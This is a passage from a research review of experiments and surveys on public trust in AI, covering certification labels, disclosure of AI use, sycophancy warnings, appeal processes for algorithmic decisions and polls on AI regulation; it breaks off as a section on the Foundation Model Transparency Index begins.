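
Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone has tried. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a proof impresses customers. It asked 520 people recruited in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it an adviser should invest. One group got an AI adviser and no information about its quality. A second got an AI adviser certified by TÜV, a German inspection body. A third got an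 AI adviser with a mathematical proof that it took clients' preferences into account, and a fourth got a certified human adviser.

| Adviser | Mean trust (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no quality information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

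Neither trust nor investment differed significantly among the three AI advisers. Tausch and colleagues ask in their subtitle whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior" and draw attention to the higher median investment for the verified adviser, but their tests do not support the conclusion that it is. Individual investments varied by about €31,000 around the mean, and people favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few different choices could move the median a long way. The investment was also hypothetical. Participants could not lose money, so the amount they chose was in effect another rating of the adviser.

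Half the participants, chosen at random, then read that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half read that it had lost 3% a year. Those who read of a gain trusted the adviser more by 1.25 standard deviations, even though the text gave market conditions as part of the reason for the result. This effect was much larger than that of a proof.

The issuer's reputation is one likely reason that labels work in some experiments and fail in others. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who work with AI and found that the credibility of the labelling authority strongly influenced their trust, though they disagreed about whether companies could certify themselves. The researchers also mention a theory that labels help most when a system already seems moderately trustworthy, and do little when people strongly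 trust or distrust it.

The wording may also matter. Tausch and colleagues told participants that certification did not ensure that the adviser functioned correctly, and that the proof did not ensure that it followed appropriate processes. In the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, participants read that a certified system "meets established criteria to be considered trustworthy" and then answered questions about whether they trusted it, so the text nearly gave them the answer. No experiment has compared the two wordings directly, but the contrast suggests that a label may persuade people less when it states its limits.

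### When the quality behind the label varies

Some experiments include both good and bad systems. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consultancy's summary of an academic experiment, describes one in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The systems varied in both certification and reliability. Before using them, people gave certified systems an average trust score of 3.53, against 3.19 for uncertified ones, and were slightly less vigilant about the certified ones. They could not yet know which certified systems were unreliable, so the extra trust in those systems was unwarranted.

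Using the system corrected much of this. Afterwards, the system's reliability was the strongest predictor of trust, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it had a certificate, and this disappointment lowered their trust in it. The certificate's one lasting benefit was that it helped users of unreliable systems follow the advice that happened to be correct.

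Users of a tool for identifying bacteria can adjust their trust in it through experience, because they find out when it is wrong. Most chatbot users never find out whether the filter against weapons requests works, or how many accounts the company has wrongly banned. If a certificate leads people to trust safeguards of this kind more than they should, that excess trust could last much longer.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, measured choices rather than trust. They gave 330 people 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews, and paid them ten pence for each correct one. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

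Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score that was true but incomplete. Every good system had a high score, so a low score always meant a bad system. But a third of the bad systems, whose flaws were in their training data, also had high scores. The value of choosing a high-scoring system therefore depended on how many bad systems were in the pool.

| Bad systems in the pool of ten | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that a random high-scoring system is right | Extra correct answers per ten decisions when people saw scores |
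|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The scores were most useful in the middle row, where they made delegating to a high-scoring system better on average than relying on oneself, which was the better choice without scores. When nine of the ten systems were bad, even a high score was unreliable and people should not have delegated to any of them, but they still delegated about a third of their decisions.

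The scores changed which systems people chose, but not how often they delegated. The odds of picking a bad system fell by about 90% when three of the ten were bad, and by 60% when six were. An experiment that measured only willingness to use AI would have missed this effect. The improvement in people's choices is better evidence for disclosure than a rise in trust would be.

A further group of 30 people saw everything about each system in the worst pool, so they could identify the one good system with certainty. They got about three more answers in ten right than people who saw only names. But they delegated only 58% of their decisions and earned nearly a fifth less than they could have by always delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust may explain why they didn't delegate more.

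These results show what disclosure can do under favourable conditions. The researchers guaranteed that every score was honest, and participants learned after each decision whether it had been correct. In practice, a company that publishes its own test results chooses which ones to show, and a customer may never learn the consequences of a bad choice.

### When disclosure lowers trust

Disclosure can also hurt those who disclose. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than those that did not. The experiments had over 5,000 participants in total, according to a news release from the researchers' university, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors'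 trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%.

Trust fell even when the disclosure said that the person had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the result. It fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, though somewhat less among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Schilke and Reimann attribute the effect to a loss of legitimacy, because using AI looks like a departure from the proper way to do the job. But trust fell further when someone else, such as a colleague with an AI detector, exposed the AI use than when the person disclosed it.

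A fall in trust after someone discloses using AI does not show that they deserve less trust. A professor may grade more or less consistently with AI, and students' reactions do not show which. Lower trust would be justified only if disclosure reliably indicated worse work.

These experiments studied people who use AI, so their results apply only partly to developers that disclose their safeguards. People who disclose their AI use are penalized because others hold that use against them. A company that describes its classifiers and tests is disclosing precautions, which few people would hold against it. If a designer says nothing, the client may never suspect that AI was involved, but people already know that an AI company makes AI, and the participants in Singapore marked down companies that explained nothing.

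The results apply better to disclosures of bad news. A developer that publishes its incidents, or the share of flagged users who turn out to be innocent, is in much the same position as the designer. It may lose trust to a rival that has the same problems but doesn't disclose them.

The larger penalty for exposure gives companies a reason to be honest, but only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company loses 10 points of trust if it admits a flaw and 15 if someone else exposes it. If the chance of exposure is *q*, a company that keeps quiet loses 15*q* points on average, so admitting the flaw is better only when *q* is above two thirds. In general, admission is better for a company's reputation when *q* exceeds the trust lost through admission divided by the trust lost through exposure. Auditors, journalists and whistleblowers can raise *q* enough to give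 even a company that cares only about its reputation a reason to admit flaws.

### Why attitudes and behaviour can diverge

Even a disclosure that moves trust in the right direction may not protect anyone. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. A third read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth also read that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

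The label that said only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The table shows the effects of the two stronger warnings compared with no label, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
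| Belief that one had been in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

People who read the warnings trusted the chatbot a little less, which was justified because it did flatter users. But they remained about as convinced that they had been right, and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues had stated in advance that the smallest effect they would consider meaningful was 0.15 standard deviations. For the belief in being right, the margins of error on the two warnings reach 0.19 and 0.20, so a small benefit remains possible. The study also measured only stated beliefs and intentions, not whether people later apologised.

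The experiment did not test the same banner on an honest chatbot, so it cannot show whether the warnings helped people recognise flattery or would have made them suspicious of any chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations for the gap. A warning appeals to people's considered judgement of the chatbot, whereas flattery may work by making them feel understood, and none of the labels reduced that feeling. They cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people even though they recognised it as insincere. People may also accept that chatbots mislead others but doubt that it happens to them.

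A third possibility is that a warning lowers people's guard by making them feel they understand the system. The robo-adviser study offers slight evidence for this. The only clear improvement from verification was in participants' confidence that they knew how the adviser worked, which rose from 2.95 to 3.30 on a five-point scale. They had learned that a proof existed, but very little about how the adviser chose investments.

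People also use things they do not trust, because they want the benefits. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, showed 1,008 American adults descriptions of AI in cars, drones, surgery, policing and content moderation. They varied how autonomous and accurate the system was, and whether government, industry or users regulated it. Support for using AI exceeded trust in it, most clearly in police surveillance. A second experiment linked this gap to a fear of missing out, hopes that later versions would be more trustworthy, and a belief that the benefits outweighed the risks. Someone with these beliefs may keep using a chatbot even after reading a critical audit of it and fully accepting the findings.

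Favourable information can also fail to make people rely on a system. In a study by Erlei and colleagues, participants could see which system was right 90% of the time but often preferred their own judgement. A measured change in trust is therefore weak evidence of a change in behaviour, whether the information is favourable or unfavourable.

A company that tested a banner warning about flattery by asking users how much they trusted the chatbot would see the expected drop in trust and might consider the problem solved. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend changing the model as well, for example so that it asks questions and offers other people's perspectives before taking the user's side.

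## Experiments on the chance to appeal

Another line of research varies what people can do when a system decides against them, whereas the experiments on labels and disclosure varied what people knew about the system. People may value simply having the option to appeal, they may care how the review works, and they will usually be happier if they win. A real appeal process combines all three, which makes their effects easy to confuse. The main experiments test the option and the design of the review, but none of them isolates the effect of winning.

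### Two early results that disagree

The experiments take their question from procedural justice research on human authorities. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2020), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, cite that research's finding that a procedure seems fairer when people have a legitimate way to contest the decision. Ethics guidelines from the OECD, the Australian government and a European expert group already said people should be able to challenge AI decisions, but didn't explain how to design a system that allows it.

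A 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues suggested that the finding also holds for algorithms. An algorithm divided goods among participants working in groups. Having "outcome control", the ability to correct or appeal a decision, made the outcome seem fairer to them. In *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) attribute the gain to people realising that such decisions have inherent limits. Someone who tries to improve a division of goods may discover that every change leaves somebody else worse off.

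*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) describes a large online experiment that tested several forms of appeal against unfavourable decisions by automated social media moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none of the designs made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control.

The experiments gave people different powers: a group that can correct an allocation changes the outcome itself, whereas a user who appeals a deleted post can only ask the company to reconsider. Participants' appeals suggest another reason. Many objected to the particular decision, but some also objected to the purpose of content moderation, the use of automation, or the inconsistency of the whole system. Even a good review of one post cannot settle those complaints.

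### An appeal that seems fair but gives little voice

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) found a clear benefit from offering an appeal. They asked 267 people to read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had used an algorithm to reject a loan application. Some read that the bank had no time for appeals. Others read that Kim could object and supply new information, and the same system would reconsider the application. The rest read that Kim could appeal to a person who had taken no part in the original decision, who would make a new one using the information Kim had already given.

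The researchers also varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether a bank employee checked decisions when the algorithm was unsure, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. Participants then rated the procedure by answering seven questions on a scale from −3 to 3.

Both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem fairer. Whether and how Kim could appeal explained about 14% of the variation in the ratings that remained after accounting for the other factors, a large effect by the usual standards of psychology. The purpose of the loan made no detectable difference to this effect.

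Of the seven questions averaged to measure fairness, the one on correctability showed by far the biggest change, and it came closest to asking whether an appeal existed. Part of the measured gain in fairness may therefore show only that participants had understood what they read. The average answers about voice in the process and influence over the outcome stayed negative even with an appeal.

| Did Kim have... | No appeal | Same system reconsiders, with new information | New human reviewer, same information |
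|---|---|---|---|
| a voice in the process? | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| influence over the outcome? | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

This narrows the conflict with the moderation experiment, in which appeals did not make people feel more in control, but some conflict remains because Vaccaro and colleagues found no gain in perceived fairness either. This may be because their participants wrote appeals, while those in the loan experiment only read that Kim could make one. An appeal process may look better to people who have not had to use it. The comparison group in the loan experiment read that the bank refused appeals for lack of time. If that excuse annoyed them, it would have made both kinds of appeal look better by contrast.

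### New information, new reviewers and reasons

Lyons and others ran a separate experiment in which each participant judged several appeal processes. According to Yurrita and colleagues, participants thought the process that let people add new information was the fairest, because it gave them a voice. When they had to make trade-offs, they cared more about the type of review and how long it took than about who the reviewer was. In the loan experiment, by contrast, the two kinds of appeal did not differ significantly in overall procedural fairness.

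The results may differ because the experiments had different designs. People who see several processes side by side can notice small differences between them. Each participant in the loan experiment saw only one process, as a banned user normally does, so that experiment is closer to a banned user's position. A company choosing between processes may still learn more from the side-by-side comparison.

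The loan experiment could not separate the effects of new information and a new reviewer, because each of its two appeals offered one without the other. The two appeals would score equally if both features made the procedure seem fairer by the same amount, or if neither feature mattered. An appeal with both might have scored higher than either, but no participant read about one.

Lyons and colleagues cite older research on human decisions, which found that appeals seemed less fair when they went back to the original decision-maker. This gives some reason to expect a new reviewer to help, but the loan experiment provides little support for it. The only difference found between its two appeals was that participants thought the new human reviewer was more ethical. The researchers had not planned this comparison, which was one of several, so the result may be due to chance.

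People generally prefer a human to review an algorithm's decision. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) proposes that this is because they expect a human to be easier to influence, which would improve their chances. In an online study, the preference was stronger among people with a greater desire for control over their lives, as this theory predicts.

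If the theory is right, the preference is poor evidence that human reviewers make better decisions. A reviewer whom users can sway may accept an innocent user's explanation of an odd conversation, but may also believe a fraudster's false story and restore the account. To learn which happens more often, someone would have to compare reviewers' decisions with the facts of each case.

In the loan experiment, participants rated procedural fairness about the same whether or not an employee checked uncertain cases before the appeal. The data were about seven times as likely if the check had no effect as if it had one. Participants thought the process was slightly less consistent and slightly more biased with the employee involved. Yet 75 of the 267 asked for more human involvement in open comments, and they may have felt that an occasional check still left the algorithm in charge. Others valued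 the speed of an automated process, which a company would partly lose by assigning a person to every case.

Participants thought the bank had informed Kim much better when it explained how each factor had counted and what would have led to approval. But the explanation did not change how much an appeal improved their rating of the procedure's fairness.

The main experiment doesn't show whether appeals work equally well without reasons, because no participant had to write an appeal. Users who know only that their account broke "the rules" have to guess what to deny, whereas knowing which conversation caused the ban would let them explain it. Reasons could therefore help people win justified appeals without making the process seem fairer to an onlooker.

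In a preliminary study of 58 people, Yurrita and colleagues asked which kinds of explanation would best help someone contest a loan decision. The most popular choice gave both the weight of each factor and the changes that would have reversed the result, but it received only 29% of the selections. The weights alone received 21%. When asked what they would contest, 28 people mentioned the factors or their weights, and 10 mentioned the use of AI itself. An appeals process that can only check whether the bank applied its formula correctly could not address many of these objections.

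### When people read that appeals do not work

The experiments on loans and moderation compare having an appeal with having none. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react when a right of appeal exists on paper but is almost useless. Their analysis covered 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, who each read one description of government work on tax returns, one on welfare applications and one on bail.

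Each description presented either human officials or an AI system with clear benefits, such as faster refunds. Some of the AI descriptions added a paragraph saying that the government had become dependent on the system, that nobody could see how it reached its decisions, or that people could hardly contest them. After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their feeling of losing control over its decisions, both from 1 to 7.

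| What participants read about | Trust in government | Feeling of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI with benefits, but hard to contest | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but government dependent on it | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but opaque | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The researchers compared every AI system with the human officials. Comparing the second and third rows is more useful for judging the effect of weak appeals, because those descriptions differ only in the added paragraph. That paragraph lowered trust by almost one point and raised the feeling of losing control by 0.86.

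The choice of comparison matters most for welfare, where trust in the hard-to-contest AI system was only 0.20 points below trust in human officials, a difference that could be due to chance. The welfare description presented these officials as slow and inconsistent, taking four to six weeks over a standard application. In all three areas, trust in the AI system was 0.8 to 1.0 points lower with the warning than without it.

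The fall in trust is harder to attribute to the lack of a proper appeal, because any of several other details in the tax description could have caused it. The description also said that the authority had cut staff, that officials approved most AI decisions without checking them, that the AI reviewed objections to its own decisions, and that a citizen had to sue to reach a human. It ended by calling the result a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". The paragraphs about dependence and opacity had almost the same effect, so participants may simply have been reacting to bad news about AI.

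A smaller test beforehand, with 301 people, showed that the message about appeals worked as intended. Those who read that AI decisions were hard to contest scored 0.90 points lower on agreement that they could effectively challenge unfair treatment by the state. Wuttke and colleagues' experiment shows that people dislike a system whose errors nobody corrects. But it did not include an AI system with a fast, competent appeal, so it cannot show how much trust a good appeal would restore.

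The fall in trust was reasonable if participants believed what they were told, that wrong decisions usually stood. This partly answers the worry that people will accept any procedure that looks fair, because they do not treat an appeal as a safeguard when they learn that it rarely corrects wrong decisions. However, a company that offers such an appeal has little reason to tell them.

### The missing effect of winning

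In a hypothetical example, people rate a company's fairness at 2 out of 7 if they cannot appeal, 3 if they appeal and lose, and 5 if they appeal and win. The average rating among people who appeal is then 3.2 if 10% of appeals succeed and 4.2 if 60% succeed. An experiment that compared these averages with the rating of 2 would find gains of 1.2 and 2.2 points, but in both cases the appeal itself adds only 1 point and the rest comes from winning.

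The hearing would add that point even if no appeal ever succeeded. To test this, researchers would have to look separately at the people who lose.

People tend to call a process fair when it gives them what they want, so Yurrita and colleagues told the story in the loan experiment in the third person to avoid this effect. Kim's application always failed, and participants never learned what happened on appeal. Their ratings therefore show what onlookers think of the option to appeal. In the goods-division experiment, people could correct the outcome, so the gain in perceived fairness may reflect both the pleasure of having a say and the benefit of a better result.

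In a more informative experiment, researchers could pay participants for a simple task and have software reject some of their work, sometimes wrongly. The researchers would know which rejections were mistakes. They could randomly vary whether participants may appeal, who reviews the appeal and how accurate the reviewer is. This would show whether participants who lose their appeals accept a careful review more readily than a careless one, and how many mistakes each kind of review corrects.

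Without such a check, perceived fairness is a weak substitute for correct decisions. Suppose one company has a polite human reviewer who sends thoughtful letters to 100 wrongly banned users but restores only five of their accounts. A second company, facing the same 100 appeals, uses a better automated check that gives no reasons but restores 60. Users might well rate the first company as fairer, even though the second corrected twelve times as many errors. Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge this danger when they call for ways to convey "appropriate" perceptions of fairness, meaning that people should see a system as fair when it is.

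Short, hypothetical scenarios also leave out much of what makes an appeal frustrating. The typical participant finished the loan study in under eight minutes and the government study in six and a half. Lyons and colleagues cite research in which social media users complained of unclear instructions, unanswered appeals and no way to reach a human. A participant who reads that Kim may appeal can easily imagine a process without these faults.

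These experiments concern loans, social media posts and public services, so applying them to chatbots takes some judgement. A ban resembles a rejected loan in that someone loses access to a service and may be able to add facts the system lacked. A refusal in the middle of a conversation is different because the user can rephrase the request or try another chatbot long before a reviewer replies. An appeal may therefore matter less for getting that answer than for getting the company to correct a filter that keeps making the same mistake.

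## What people say in surveys

Most of the experiments on labels and appeals used invented cases, whereas surveys ask people what they want from real governments and companies. Large majorities in most countries want laws, independent checks, information and a way to challenge decisions. It is much less clear whether these measures would change how people feel or whether people would use them.

### What people expect to make them comfortable

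*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, is the survey that comes closest to covering governance, recourse and disclosure together. It surveyed 3,513 UK residents between 25 October and 24 November 2024. Respondents came from a panel of randomly selected members, and 62% of those invited took part.

The researchers asked people what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with the use of AI, and let them choose several answers. The most common answer was laws and regulation, which 72% chose, up from 62% two years earlier. Procedures for appealing AI decisions were chosen by 65%, and information on how AI systems had made decisions about them by 61%.

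Participants gave up nothing by choosing an extra answer, so the percentages do not show what they would give up for an appeal process. The question was also about comfort, so someone might choose "laws" because a law would prevent harm, or because it would be reassuring whether or not anyone enforced it. People also do not always predict their own reactions well. Many say independent checks would reassure them, but certification seals left trust unchanged in some of the experiments.

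The researchers also asked participants to weigh explanations against accuracy, after telling them that AI may decide faster and more accurately than a human but that nobody may be able to explain how it did so. Even so, 62% thought an explanation should always accompany a decision, and only 8% thought accuracy mattered more. The question included no error rates, and some of the 62% might have answered differently if told that an explainable system wrongly refused twice as many people as an unexplainable one.

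*Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports a follow-up poll of 1,928 UK adults in late 2025 that included some trade-offs. Of these adults, 89% agreed that AI products should not be rolled out until proved safe, "even if this slows things down". Only 38% thought it important to keep up with other countries if that meant lighter rules. These answers are better evidence of priorities than choices from a list of options with no stated downsides, although a delay to unnamed products is still an abstract downside.

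### Agreement on rules, disagreement on who makes them

The largest study, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG paid for part of the research, but a University of Melbourne team ran it independently.

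Across all countries, 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems and 54% were wary. When asked whether "regulation of AI is needed", 70% agreed and 17% disagreed. Some versions of the question named a particular use, such as health care. India was the only country without a majority in favour, at 48%.

Some of this agreement may come from a habit of agreeing with any statement in a questionnaire. In the United Arab Emirates, 57% agreed that regulation was needed, 68% agreed that existing rules and safeguards were adequate, and a majority agreed that there was already too much regulation. A person could consistently hold all three views, but it seems unlikely that so many did.

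Gillespie and colleagues also asked what would make people more willing to trust an AI system. Of those surveyed, 84% said that being able to correct, override or challenge its output would, and about as many said the same of monitoring its accuracy or training the staff who use it. The figure for assurance by an independent third party was lower, at 74%. The public seems to find outside audits slightly less reassuring than measures a company could run itself.

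Americans expressed similar demand for rules in autumn 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 86% of adults would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 24% had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. The poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, but the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, barely changed since March.

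In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025. The share was 74% among Democrats and 61% among Republicans. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) likewise describes distrust of large technology companies across parties.

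People agree much less about who should do the regulating, and their answers depend on the options they get:

- Navigator Research found the most trust in independent experts outside both government and the AI industry.
- A Harris poll covered in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) found that 74% of American voters wanted a bipartisan government agency.
- In the 47-country study, where people could support several kinds of regulator, international law did best with 76%. A dedicated, independent AI regulator did worst with 64%, just behind the industry itself.
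- In the British survey, 58% thought an independent regulator should be most responsible for safe use, and 58% chose the companies. People under 45 leaned towards companies and those over 55 towards regulators.

In the United States, 39% of adults trust neither main party to handle AI well, according to a poll of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September by the polling centre AP-NORC and reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). "The public wants regulation" is a fair summary of the polls, but it does not show which body a government should set up.

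### What predicts trust in AI

Gillespie and colleagues used a statistical model with four drivers to find which attitudes go with trust in AI. The institutional driver combines the belief that current laws and safeguards are sufficient with confidence that governments, companies and universities will develop and use AI in the public interest. The other three are expected benefits, AI literacy (knowledge, skill and training) and worry about risks. In the model, each driver can be linked to acceptance of AI directly or through trust.

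The model estimates the strength of each link while holding the other drivers constant. The link from trust to acceptance is 0.43, so a driver's indirect link to acceptance through trust is its link to trust multiplied by 0.43. The last column shows the sum of the direct and indirect links.

| Driver | Link to trust | Direct link to acceptance | Total link to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
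| Expected benefits | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| AI literacy | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Worry about risks | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

Institutions have by far the strongest link to trust, and the statistical model accounts for 79% of the variation in trust between people. There are three reasons this doesn't show that better laws would produce more trust.

The link between belief in institutional safeguards and trust in AI may come partly from overlap in the survey questions. One statement used to measure safeguards was that there are enough of them "to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI, and agreeing with that is close to saying that you trust AI.

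The driver also measures people's beliefs about the law, which may have little to do with the law itself. In the same study, 83% knew of no law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, yet on average 43% agreed that the rules and safeguards were adequate. Even if everyone who knew of a rule was among the 43%, about a quarter of the sample must have agreed without knowing of one. A government could in principle raise such beliefs with an advertising campaign.

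Finally, the arrows in the model are assumptions, because the researchers asked each person everything at the same time and could not observe which attitude came first. There is some reason to doubt these assumptions. In the 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, the average rating of laws and safeguards was the same in both years, but trust in AI fell in most of them. Something other than views about regulation must have contributed to the fall, perhaps more experience of chatbots' mistakes.

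Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Beyond the machine*, avoid part of the first problem by asking about institutions in general. In November 2024 they surveyed 1,040 people in the UK and 2,195 in Japan, who rated their trust in AI, government and university scientists from 1 to 7. People who trusted government, scientists or other people more also trusted AI more, even after the researchers accounted for age, education, politics, and hopes and fears about AI.

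Trust in government is modestly linked to trust in AI. In both Japan and the UK, one extra point of trust in government went with about 0.12 extra points of trust in AI. Two otherwise similar people at opposite ends of the government scale would therefore differ by about 0.7 points in their trust in AI. Trust in institutions also cannot fully explain why average trust in AI was 3.41 in Japan and only 2.48 in the UK, since the British trusted scientists and other people more than the Japanese did.

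Pickering and colleagues say they cannot claim a causal relationship. People who trust the government may trust AI because they expect officials to control it. People who have found AI useful may also come to think that the authorities are managing it well. Or some people may be more trusting than others, or readier to give high scores.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* contains results that fit all of these explanations. Across 25 countries, a median of 55% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 32% did not. Trust ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. In 19 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it, by 35 percentage points in Greece. Supporters of the governing party were also more trusting in most countries, although they lived under the same laws as everyone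 else.

To learn whether regulation raises trust, researchers would have to follow the same people before and after a new law and compare them with people in a similar country that passed no such law. They would also need to check whether the law made AI systems safer, because Pickering and colleagues warn that misplaced trust may worsen harm where oversight is weak.

### Using what one does not trust

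Many people use AI despite saying they don't trust it. In the 47-country study, 66% of people used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% were regular users who were unwilling to trust it. The gap between use and trust has widened. In the 17 countries surveyed twice, employees' use of AI at work rose from 54% in 2022 to 67% in 2024, while trust mostly declined.

People can be wary of AI in general and still use it sensibly for low-stakes tasks. Gillespie and colleagues found that people had more faith in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security or effects on society. Someone may ask a chatbot for a recipe while doubting that its maker handles personal data well.

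Other answers are harder to reconcile with caution. About two in three employees admitted relying on AI output at work without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The two-in-three figure covers employees, not the general public, but it suggests that people can report wariness in a survey and still behave as if they trusted AI completely. Pressure to use AI may be part of the reason, as half of employees feared being left behind if they did not.

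Distrust may affect how much people use AI. According to King's College London, over 40% of people in a British survey were limiting their use, and even the heaviest users were ambivalent. Navigator Research found that AI's heaviest users and biggest fans wanted more regulation. Growing use therefore does not show that people are satisfied with the safeguards, and those who call for regulation may keep using AI even if they do not get it.

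### Whether people would use a right to complain

In April 2025, a survey of 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States found strong agreement that users should have the right to complain if AI systems do not respect their rights and interests. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) reports no marked differences between the countries on this point.

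More specific questions get similar answers. IT Brief Australia reports that 81% of people in a privacy survey wanted a right to human review and 79% wanted to be told when an organisation was using AI. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) describes a Johns Hopkins University survey of 2,122 American adults in which more than 73% wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits. The digital rights group EFF cites a survey in which 91% wanted a way to correct the data behind an algorithm's decision.

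These questions mostly concerned decisions about people's lives or data, where a wrong answer may deprive someone of a benefit or medical treatment. None covered a chatbot account closed by mistake, whether people had ever tried to complain, or how much time they would spend on a complaint.

People can use a right only if they realise that it applies to them. In the British survey, 93% had heard of driverless cars, but only 18% had heard of AI for assessing eligibility for welfare benefits, and 24% of AI for assessing whether someone will repay a loan. People might well want to appeal such decisions, but most would not suspect that AI had played a part.

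Experience with online platforms suggests that a legal right can remain little known for years. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to platforms generally since February 2024, requires them to give reasons for blocking an account and to offer a complaints procedure. A survey of nine European countries by CEDMO, a Central European media observatory, and the polling firm Ipsos found that only about a fifth of people had heard of the law. In May 2025, the bodies that settle such disputes out of court complained of low visibility and limited uptake (Tar, 2025, *EU dispute resolution bodies press regulators to raise awareness of users' rights*).

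How researchers ask about awareness affects the result. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2025), showed people a list of their information rights, and 76% of the online population recognised at least one. The same share said they had exercised one. However, recognising a right on a list is easier than remembering it after a company has closed an account.

*Many users are unfamiliar with their rights on online platforms*, from the Dutch consumer regulator ACM, draws on studies conducted between 2023 and 2025 with more than 1,800 consumers and 600 business users. Two thirds of the consumers, about 1,200 people, had experienced problems of the kind the Digital Services Act covers, such as blocked accounts, missing explanations and platforms they could reach only through a chatbot. Yet ACM had received fewer than 700 reports from the whole country since the law took effect.

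Some of those consumers may have complained to the platform instead, and others may have had problems too minor to report. But many did not know they could notify anyone. Two thirds of the reports the Dutch regulator did receive concerned companies based in other EU countries, so it had to forward them to authorities abroad. If the message announcing a ban also explained how to appeal, people would at least get the information when they need it, without having to remember a law.

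## What AI companies disclose: audits of their documents

Surveys show that people want information about AI. Researchers can measure how much of it companies already publish by comparing their documents with a checklist. The largest project of this kind is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other American universities. A foundation model is a large model with many uses, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), appeared in December 2025 and gave 13 companies scores out of 100. The average was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

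### How the index works

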